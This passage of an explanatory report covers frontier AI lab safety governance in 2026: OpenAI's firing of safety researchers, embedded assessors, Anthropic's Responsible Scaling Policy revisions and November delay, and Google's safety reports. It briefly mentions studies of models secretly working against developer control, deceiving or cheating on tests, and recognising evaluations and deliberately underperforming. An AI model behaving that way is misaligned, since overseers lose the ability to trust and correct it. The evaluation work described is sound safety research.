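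On October 1, the day the second pause ended, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published an open letter on October 8 denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. They addressed it to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the internal Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

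Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said the company gave him no further details. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

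The researchers also wrote that OpenAI's internal and public statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as they had before. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

OpenAI responded the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that this was a significant breach of trust. It said the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns or speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company also sent employees an internal memo.

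OpenAI did not say what information the researchers had shared or which policies they had broken, so outsiders can't tell whether the researchers exposed secrets that METR had no need to see or discussed matters that the investigation required. Both accounts could be largely true. An employee might give an evaluator useful information without permission, and the company might then enforce a rule that it would have overlooked if the evaluator had been less critical. No public evidence shows that OpenAI enforced its rules selectively, but the company has not given outsiders a way to rule that out.

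OpenAI has legitimate reasons to control what its staff share. Details of its safeguards could help attackers, and other companies would like to know how it trains its models. METR had accepted such limits in June, when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. It worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's public summary. But this also gave the people responsible for OpenAI's reputation some control over what an evaluator could publish.

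The dismissals may discourage other employees even if OpenAI was right about the three researchers. Some of Boeing's reviewers had likewise worried about what would happen if they reported pressure. OpenAI's staff now knew that contact with an outside evaluator could get them fired, but not exactly what contact was forbidden. Explaining the rule in detail, even without disclosing the evidence against the individuals, would have reduced this problem.

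### Safety cases and checks before staff use a model

On September 28, during the second pause, OpenAI proposed a stricter way to decide whether training should continue. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Safety cases, which the aviation and nuclear industries already use, are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, working procedures and the investigation of model misbehavior.

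For example, a safety case for a training run might claim that the model cannot reach the internet. Staff would have to list the barriers, show how they tested each one and explain what would happen if one failed. A reviewer could look for a weak step in the argument, such as a project that the barriers didn't cover. This would be more informative than a list of completed tests, though a team that wants to start training may still choose evidence that supports its case.

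OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that AI developers might struggle to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because more capable models can behave in unexpected ways. Nobody can yet calculate how a new model will behave the way an engineer can often calculate how much weight a part will bear before it breaks. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to turn these practices into formal rules.

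The company also added checks at earlier stages. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that by September 9, OpenAI had introduced an alignment test that Astra had to pass before more employees could use it. By November, OpenAI required a review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release. These checks address a weakness exposed by the Hugging Face incident, which is that a model can do harm long before customers get it.

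Under the Preparedness Framework, safety reviewers still make recommendations to leaders who also want to release the model. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, promised that the company would slow or stop work it could not make safe enough. The pauses make that promise more credible than it would have been a year earlier, but it does not give reviewers a veto.

### The four embedded assessors

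An embedded assessor works inside a company and can examine material that outsiders don't normally see. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leaders of several AI companies called for such assessors in September 2026 as a first step in pacing the development of advanced AI, and the companies committed to giving them employee-like access. Altman made his pledge on September 12, after Anthropic made one.

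On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. Their work ranges from independent audits to something closer to technical help.

| Assessor | What it will study | Access and time |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers |
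| Goodfire | What happens inside a model as it trains, to help find faults | Its researchers will analyze the internal workings of models |
| METR | Bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that existing tests missed | Versions of the model saved during training, records of its behavior and monitoring data |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests |

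METR can set its own priorities within the agreed run, and has preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring too. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire may be very useful, but it may not be the best judge of whether OpenAI's safeguards are adequate.

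Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* supports him on this point, stating that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more models or documents, but OpenAI decides whether to provide them. OpenAI must also approve the people Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

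Transluce has more financial independence than the safety staff at NASA and Boeing had, because it accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing power, equipment and office space. However, the two organizations plan to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 and have not settled its terms. An assessor that hopes for broader access next time may hesitate to publish harsh criticism now.

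### What the assessors may publish

Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI can read it in advance and ask Transluce to remove trade secrets and other confidential information. Transluce can say publicly if these removals affected its conclusions, and will report what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Under similar terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo plans to publish two reports that include the questions it could not assess.

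These rules make it harder for OpenAI to hide an unfavorable result completely. If an assessor finds that a monitor misses a certain type of attack, OpenAI could reasonably remove the details, since publishing them would help attackers. But the assessor could still say that the monitor has a serious weakness. Readers would have to take the assessor's word for it, which is better than having only OpenAI's.

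Another restriction is that Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumors and mistakes, but a single employee's warning may be hard to verify if OpenAI refuses to confirm it and the evidence is confidential. Apollo is allowed to report that OpenAI refused. Employees may also be less willing to talk to assessors after the October dismissals.

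When Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce first goes to its contact at the company and can then appeal to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also take a concern directly to the committee, which will receive the unredacted report. Andrew Harris had no comparable channel at Microsoft. But the committee is part of OpenAI's governance, so no outside body can order the company to provide access.

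GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every three months, and clear ways to escalate disputes. Transluce's agreement has a clear process for disputes, but six weeks is far from continuous assessment. The paper also recommends that assessors examine the security controls and permissions of AI agents used inside a company. The four pilots concentrate on alignment and monitoring, although weak controls on agents contributed to the Hugging Face incident.

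Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally but cannot publish any results about it. This is the most serious restriction for outsiders. OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep unreleased models secret, but the break-in at Hugging Face happened during internal tests, and a research model caused the second pause. If Transluce finds a similar danger in an internal model, it can tell the Safety and Security Committee, but the public may not learn of it.

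## Anthropic's written safety commitments from 2023 to 2026

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in September 2023 the company published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In it, Anthropic tried to set out in advance which model abilities would oblige it to stop, whereas OpenAI's leaders decided on their 2026 pauses as problems arose. Anthropic withdrew that promise in February 2026. In November, it delayed its next generation of models, although no rule required it to.

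### What the first policy promised

Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on biosafety levels, the graded precautions that laboratories take with dangerous germs. It put the Claude models of 2023 at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what someone could do with a search engine or a textbook, or if it showed a limited ability to act on its own. Each higher level required stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's central promise was to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

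Anthropic planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with improvements in method, and at least every three months. The tests were meant to trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the dangerous level. A model that just missed triggering the warning would therefore be tested again before it could become dangerous.

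The promise to pause always had exceptions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI. Version 2.0, from October 2024, added an exception for a more ordinary situation. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. OpenAI adopted a similar clause the following year.

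After the first year, Anthropic checked its own compliance and found four shortfalls, which its page of RSP updates still lists (Anthropic, 2026). Staff finished one set of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it answer many times and keeping the best answer. In one area, staff had not designed the tests to give the sixfold margin because they could not predict it with confidence. They had also replaced some placeholder tests without updating the policy.

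These are small failures, and few companies publish such a list. But in three of the four cases, Anthropic's remedy included changing the policy. For example, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushed tests are worse. That argument is sensible, but standards usually weaken this way, because the people who miss a requirement are best placed to explain why it was too strict.

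### Seventy-two hours for Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In mid-February 2025, Anthropic was days from releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet and under pressure to keep up with its rivals. Senior members of the safety team told the chief executive, Dario Amodei, that without the right safeguards the model could help someone create a biological weapon, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025). In the same story, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that staff offered to finish the necessary tests in 72 hours and that Amodei told them to take longer.

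OpenAI's staff had been similarly short of time with GPT-4o nine months earlier. At Anthropic, the executive who wanted the launch gave the testers more time. People who offer to work for three days on little sleep may also be telling their boss what they think he wants to hear, so his refusal probably affected what staff offered the next time.

The extra testing can't have delayed the model by much more than a week, though, because Anthropic released it on February 24. Staff concluded that the model didn't need ASL-3 safeguards but that the next one might. The decision to delay was also Amodei's, and the safety team couldn't have overruled him if he had accepted the 72 hours.

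### How ASL-3 gave many departments one deadline

Anthropic released the next model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said Anthropic wasn't certain that the model could help a novice build a far more destructive weapon, but couldn't rule it out (reported in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*).

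Holden Karnofsky, who works on the RSP at Anthropic, has described how the ASL-3 requirement coordinated many departments that would otherwise have had their own priorities. In plans published in October 2024, Anthropic said it wanted to prevent misuse with filters that check questions and answers as a user types, slower monitoring that looks for patterns afterward, quick repairs when someone finds a way around the filters, and a process for vetting customers who need exemptions. This required researchers to train the filters, product engineers to fit them into the service, and other staff to investigate the hard cases.

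Protecting the model weights involved even more of the company. Anthropic planned to buy laptops directly from manufacturers, allow only approved programs to run on them, search its offices for listening devices, and plant fake model weights that would reveal an intruder. No single employee would have permanent access to the real weights. Some of this work falls to purchasing and building managers, who have little reason to treat it as urgent.

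The written requirement made the safeguards urgent because the model couldn't launch without them. Managers who wanted the launch now needed the security staff to finish, so the pressure to ship helped safety in this case. Google's error budget has the same effect on developers. Anthropic's researchers had found that an early version of the filters increased the computing power needed to run a model by about 24%.

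Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so his account is an insider's. But it fits the public dates. Anthropic described the safeguards in October 2024, came close to needing them in February 2025, and had them running in May.

Anthropic also made the ASL-3 security standard easier to meet in version 2.2, released on May 14, 2025, eight days before the launch of Claude Opus 4. The standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new version also excluded all other sophisticated insiders, and any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Few companies can stop a determined expert on their own staff, so the original requirement may have been unrealistic. But Anthropic made the change about a week before the requirement would have applied, when pressure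 to launch makes it hard for a company to judge that fairly.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic called it a comprehensive rewrite, and said in a post explaining the reasons that the new version kept what had worked and made the company's decisions more transparent (Anthropic, 2026).

| | Versions 1.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses development and deployment | Anthropic may pause but doesn't promise to do so alone |
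| If rivals are less careful | Exceptions that let Anthropic loosen its own rules | A separate appendix on what Anthropic will do in response to competitors |
| Goals for safety work | Safeguards that a model must have at each level | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that Anthropic sets and can revise |
| What the public gets | Key information about tests and safeguards | Risk Reports covering all released models, with outside review in some cases |

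The appendix in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains what remains of the old promise. Anthropic would still delay a model that posed a serious risk of catastrophe, but only while it had a significant lead over its competitors. That condition may seldom hold, since Amodei himself estimated in November 2026 that the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart.

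Readers of version 3.0 asked whether Anthropic could still pause if it wanted to, and version 3.1 confirmed in April that it could. Any company can decide to stop its own work, so Anthropic never needed a policy to allow a pause. The earlier versions were valuable because they limited its freedom to continue.

### Whether the promise to pause was worth keeping

Karnofsky argued that the promise had created poor incentives. A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could stop the company, so everyone involved had a reason to hope that it hadn't, and the findings increasingly depended on judgment. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that the threshold was getting harder to rule out and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". Staff at NASA and Boeing had made similar judgments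 under schedule pressure and had often decided in favor of the schedule.

He also objected that some of the required security was out of reach. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, had concluded that no company could yet protect its model weights from the most capable government hackers, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. A company that promised to wait for that level of security might wait years, with the timing up to the government. The ASL-3 requirement had succeeded because staff could meet it in a few months of hard work.

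His last argument was that rivals would carry on. RogerDearnaley illustrated this reasoning with numbers in a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. If the development of very powerful AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic gets there first and a 60% chance when anyone else does, then stopping alone looks unwise.

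The numbers are guesses, but they make it easier to see what the argument leaves out. If Anthropic has a 30% chance of getting there first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 60% = 66%, six points better than if it had dropped out. But if Anthropic's presence also speeds up the race, and the hurry lowers every company's chance of a good outcome by seven points, the total falls to 59%, slightly worse than if Anthropic had dropped out. The case for continuing therefore depends on how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals, which nobody has measured well.

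Amodei answers that Anthropic also makes its rivals more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is racing toward superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same, which is a poor trade if its own standards are too low. Others did imitate the policy, and GovAI credits such frameworks with laying a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

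Critics of version 3.0 argue that a rule does not bind a company that revises it when it becomes burdensome. Anthropic removed its promise to pause after 29 months, two weeks after acknowledging that it might soon be unable to rule out that a model had reached a capability threshold. In 2025, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* cited a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company, who had warned in February 2024 that voluntary arrangements work for a while but that competitive pressure takes over as AI approaches human ability.

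Karnofsky may be right that a pause by Anthropic alone would have done little good. But the critics are right to distrust promises of this kind, because rivals were just as likely to continue in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise, as in 2026, when it took the promise back. Employees, customers and officials who relied on the promise in between were relying on something Anthropic could withdraw. The board had to approve changes to the policy after consulting a separate trust, but neither body prevented this one.

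### Limited access to Mythos

In April 2026, about six weeks after the rewrite, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a model it could have sold, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it only to selected organizations, many of which maintain widely used software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Anthropic said the RSP had not required this restriction.

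Anthropic limited access to its strongest model even though this reduced the number of customers who could pay for it, which is evidence that safety concerns still affected releases without a promise to pause. The lost revenue is hard to estimate because the organizations given access included large companies, and calling a model too dangerous to sell is good advertising for a company's other models. Anthropic later released the model anyway, according to a timeline in The Next Web that also covers its weakened pledge and its application to sell shares. Giving defenders a head start before release is a reasonable plan, similar to OpenAI's for Astra, but no published rule determined how long the head start should be.

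### The August risk report and METR's reviews

Under version 3.0, Anthropic replaced part of its promise with information, so much depends on the quality of that information. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the danger from misaligned models. It attributed the change to "recent incident disclosures" about how models had behaved in hacking tests, though it thought its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low". The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the change reflected uncertainty rather than new evidence. The figure in that headline shows that Anthropic's reporting could produce embarrassing facts as well as reassuring ones.

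Anthropic also had its own AI, a copy of Claude Mythos 5, review the report with access to internal messages, documents and code. An AI can read far more of a company's records than a visiting expert. However, Anthropic had trained this reviewer, and the report was partly about whether Anthropic's models could be trusted.

In an outside review of the report in November 2026, METR said Anthropic had understated how much its progress was speeding up. METR had also examined internal data for a separate study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

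This mattered because the RSP has a threshold for that kind of acceleration. A company crosses it when AI compresses two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.1 specifies that this means progress in what AI systems can do overall, not twice as much work from each researcher, which would be much easier to reach. METR's estimate used a more recent baseline period and covered only well-specified tasks, so it didn't settle whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

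Five days after METR published, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amended version of the securities filing for its stock listing. It said the decision was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The threshold counts expected as well as observed acceleration, so the declaration followed the rule as written. That may explain the decision, but outside pressure may also have contributed, since METR's findings would have made a denial awkward and a company that misleads investors in such a filing can face lawsuits and penalties.

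The declaration had much milder consequences than it would have had a year earlier. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 had a similar threshold, for AI that dramatically accelerates its own development, and called for safeguards beyond ASL-3 once a model reached it. If those safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to pause or use one of its exceptions. Version 3.0 removed that obligation nine months before Anthropic would have faced it.

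METR's experience also showed the limits of outside review. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason, and in this case also a safety reason, but it means readers can't check METR's conclusion. They are still better off than with the August report alone, because someone without a stake in Anthropic's revenue had read the data and disagreed.

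### Jacob Coxon's resignation

In early September 2026, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and put his own estimate of that risk above 10% within ten years. Trent is a harsh critic who describes existential risk as Anthropic's marketing department.

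Coxon left Anthropic and Hubinger stayed, although they apparently agreed about the danger. Someone who thinks Anthropic lowers the risk can share Hubinger's view and keep working there, for much the same reason Karnofsky gave for not pausing alone. Neither man's choice is good evidence about whether the company keeps its rules. Leaving did allow Coxon to criticize the company freely, and he later spoke at a protest outside its headquarters.

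Anthropic has given its staff ways to object without leaving. Its updated policy on reporting violations of the RSP, published in March 2026, protects employees from retaliation and lets them ask informally whether something might be a violation. But this channel works only when there is a rule to violate, so an employee who thinks the whole company is moving too fast has nothing to report under version 3.0. Under the earlier versions, they could at least have argued that a model was past its threshold.

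Days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he attributed his change of mind partly to how fast AI had been advancing since roughly that summer. An essay of nearly 4,000 words takes time to write, so the resignation is unlikely to have prompted it. But over the following weeks, both men's statements made it harder for Anthropic to carry on as before.

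### The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the stock listing

Anthropic has an unusual body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, that is supposed to protect the company's mission from its investors. The trustees are a small group with no financial stake in Anthropic. They hold a special class of shares that lets them choose some of the directors, and eventually most of them. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally weigh the public interest against profit.

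The Trust was slow to use its main power, which is appointing directors. TIME reported, citing the company's general counsel and incorporation documents, that the trustees would appoint three of the five directors by November 2024. In 2025, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* noted that the company's website still listed only four directors in all. Directors chosen by the Trust became a majority in April 2026, about 17 months late and two months after the board approved version 3.0.

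The trustees' power to choose directors is strong, but it doesn't let them stop a release themselves. They would have to persuade the directors to overrule Amodei, or appoint directors who would. Version 3.2 of the RSP, also from April 2026, gave them more practical powers. They can now request an outside review of a risk report, they must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic has to brief them regularly. Their role resembles that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, except that the trustees don't sit on the board they oversee. A large enough majority of the shareholders can change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, so the Trust's independence depends on how hard that majority is to assemble.

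On November 19, 2026, Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq after an $81 billion initial public offering, the largest on record (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Every safety decision now visibly affects, or appears to affect, the wealth of the company's employees and investors. Shareholders who bought into a fast-growing company may object if it slows down, and directors who want to keep them happy can respond to that pressure without a formal order.

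The listing also gave outsiders some new leverage. Anthropic must now tell investors about serious risks, and false statements carry legal penalties that breaking a voluntary safety policy does not. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to weigh the public interest. They need 2% of the shares if the company is private, but $2 million worth is enough if it is listed. For a company worth $1 trillion, 2% would be $20 billion. A modest investment fund could therefore now bring such a lawsuit, though it would be hard to win because courts usually defer to directors in these cases.

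On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside the San Francisco headquarters, calling for a ban on using AI to build more capable AI. Coxon spoke at this protest. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a few days earlier, a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

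### What Anthropic delayed in November 2026

Eleven days after the listing, Amodei published his second essay on slowing down. News organizations disagreed about what he had announced. The Associated Press reported a delay in training. CNN's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in releases. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay in the release.

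Amodei's own text resolves this, because he describes several separate measures. In the paragraph StanislavKrym reproduces, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. The pause in releases applied to other models, which Anthropic had already trained.

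| Measure | What Anthropic held back | Reason given | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay | The start of training for the next generation | Better security for the weights and better alignment | January at the earliest, later if Anthropic is not satisfied |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Filters against misuse were not good enough for more capable models | When the filters improve |
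| Limit on internal use | Full use of one frontier model by staff | More testing, monitoring and controls | No date given |
| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier model in research on its successors | A first step toward a speed limit on AI that improves AI | 14 days after training |

The confusion is understandable, since a model that starts training six weeks late will probably also come out late. The scope of the release pause is less clear. Anthropic had introduced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier in November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026). So customers could still get models that were only weeks old.

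Amodei wrote that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the pretraining delay. Both of OpenAI's pauses had followed one. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. If Anthropic led its nearest rival by three months, the delay would use up almost half of that lead. But OpenAI had just lost time to its own pauses, so Anthropic would lose less ground by slowing down then than at most other times.

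Outsiders can't easily tell whether the delay was real. A LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would now use its computers for the later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Smaller internal research continued during the delay. Without a schedule from before the decision, outsiders have only Amodei's word that pretraining would have started in November. But lying about it would be a large risk for him, because hundreds of employees would presumably know, and he had just sold shares to the public.

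Anthropic has begun hosting embedded assessors from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, who have what Johnson describes as "employee-like access". They could check the training schedule and how the company used its chips in December. It would be very useful if one of them published what they found.

Moving staff is stronger evidence than the delay because it is harder to reverse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that in recent months Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees from the teams that build its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with no date for their return. It was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior leaders in model development. Parmy Olson had counted only about 373 full-time safety staff at four leading companies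 combined, so this is a big change even if the two counts use different definitions. Constantin also reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

These people will need time to become useful, because an expert in pretraining doesn't necessarily know how to catch an intruder, just as Windows developers made poor penetration testers in 2002. Amodei also didn't say what would prevent managers from moving them back if a rival got ahead, so Anthropic's staff figures for 2027 will be a better test of the commitment than the announcement.

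The 14-day wait delays research much less. If each new model makes Anthropic's research 20% faster than the last one did, staff using the old model for 14 days do what would have taken about 11.7 days with the new one, so the company loses a little over two days. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model can help build the next, which would lose the company 10 to 15 days on the same assumption. The 14-day wait may still be worthwhile, because it gives staff time to find out whether a model is trustworthy before using it to develop its successor. Amodei called this wait an experiment and said it might get longer.

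The essay also asked Congress to slow the whole industry, and Amodei repeated that he considered stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The delay fits that position. Anthropic said it wanted to improve security before more training, which was close to what the RSP would once have required. But the earlier policy specified the required safeguards publicly before anyone knew which model would need them, while in November the decision to restart depended on whether Anthropic was satisfied with its own progress.

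Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Nolan reports that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened that morning, and AiSeek, citing CNBC, gives a rise of 5% for the Monday after a volatile first week of trading. The delay may not have caused the rise. Over the weekend, rumors had spread that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which could have attracted buyers by suggesting that its models were more powerful than people thought. The shares had also been trading for less than two weeks, too short a time to know how much they normally moved in a day. The rise shows only that a six-week delay did not cause a sell-off when Anthropic was among the leaders and had $81 billion in new money.

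## Safety review at Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Moonshot

Much of the evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic comes from former employees and the companies' own long reports. Less is known about how Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Moonshot decide what to ship, but each has made at least one decision that outsiders can examine. In several cases, the company let people use a product before the usual review or safety report because it regarded the product as experimental, low-risk or only a test.

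### Who reviews a Gemini release

Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, has a Responsibility and Safety Council that reviews its projects. The AGI Safety Council works with it on extreme risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future AI that could match people at most kinds of thinking. Shane Legg, a cofounder of the company and its chief AGI scientist, leads the AGI Safety Council, according to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*.

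Google also has a frontier safety framework, which defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. The February 2025 version listed both councils and a compliance council elsewhere in Google among the bodies that could approve the plan for a model approaching such a level. It is unclear whether any of them could stop a release that top executives wanted. Legg knows the models well, but he also helps lead the company that wants to release them.

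Some of Google's checks have fixed pass marks. Before launch, Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model from December 2025, had to meet child safety thresholds developed by expert teams, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*. No public record shows how often missing such a threshold has delayed a model.

### Google's safety reports from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 4

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without publishing anything about its safety tests. At a summit in Seoul the year before, it had promised to disclose its models' abilities and limits and to be open about its risk assessments. According to a timeline by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini said on April 3 that the company had not published a model card, a short safety and performance document, because it considered the release "experimental". Google told Fortune (2025) that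 it had tested the model before release and that the documents were coming.

The six-page card came out in mid-April. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called its information on safety tests "meager", Fortune reported. Google said it was inaccurate to suggest that it had broken its promises. A longer report followed in late June. In August, British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust in a letter that asked it, among other things, to explain what it meant by "deployment", according to Fortune (2025).

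Google had a reasonable defense. The Seoul promise set no deadline for publishing, and a report does not make a model safer if the company has already tested it. But anyone could use the model for free, so the word "experimental" reflected Google's plans for it more than the risk to users. The label let Google postpone the report, much as the word "action" let NASA postpone work on the foam. That spring, OpenAI similarly published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model".

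Google's documentation has improved a great deal since then.

| Model | Release | Safety documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | To the public on March 25, 2025 | Six-page card in mid-April, longer report in late June |
| Gemini 3 Pro | To the public on November 18, 2025 | Card the same day, and a report under the safety framework that month |
| Gemini 4 Argon | To selected security specialists on September 30, 2026, and more widely in October | Card and a report of more than 90 pages in October |

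The blogger thezvi noted that the Gemini 3 documents came much sooner than those for Gemini 2.5, but objected that Google did not name the outside organizations that tested the model. Without names, nobody can ask the testers whether Google described their findings fairly.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers far more than the 2025 card. It has sections on outside testing for misuse involving weapons of mass destruction, hacking and harmful manipulation, on attempts to get around the model's safeguards, and on whether the model recognized tests and deliberately did badly on them. The report also lists the key assumptions behind its assessment of whether people could lose control of the model, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can challenge a particular assumption, as with a safety case.

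Google gave Gemini 4 Argon first to people who defend computer systems, Riley reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (2026). It did the same with its next, stronger model, Carbon. Selected defenders got access from October 28, and Google also took part in the US government's voluntary pre-release testing, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). Businesses and consumers got access on November 10. Holding back a finished model for 13 days is evidence that security concerns affected the release, though the delay was short and Google had promised everyone else access "as soon as possible".

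Google released another model, Neon, eight days after Carbon's general release. It was Google's fourth in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). That pace creates an incentive to reuse old safety assessments. Google had relied on its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro for Gemini 3 Flash because Flash was the less capable of the two. That reasoning is sound for a weaker model, but Carbon was stronger than Argon, and Neon scored slightly higher than Carbon on Artificial Analysis' main index. Even a small gain can matter if the earlier model was close to a critical level.

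In early November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page listed a card for Argon but none yet for Carbon. Only selected defenders could use Carbon then, so this was not a repeat of the 2025 delay.

### Meta's automated risk reviews

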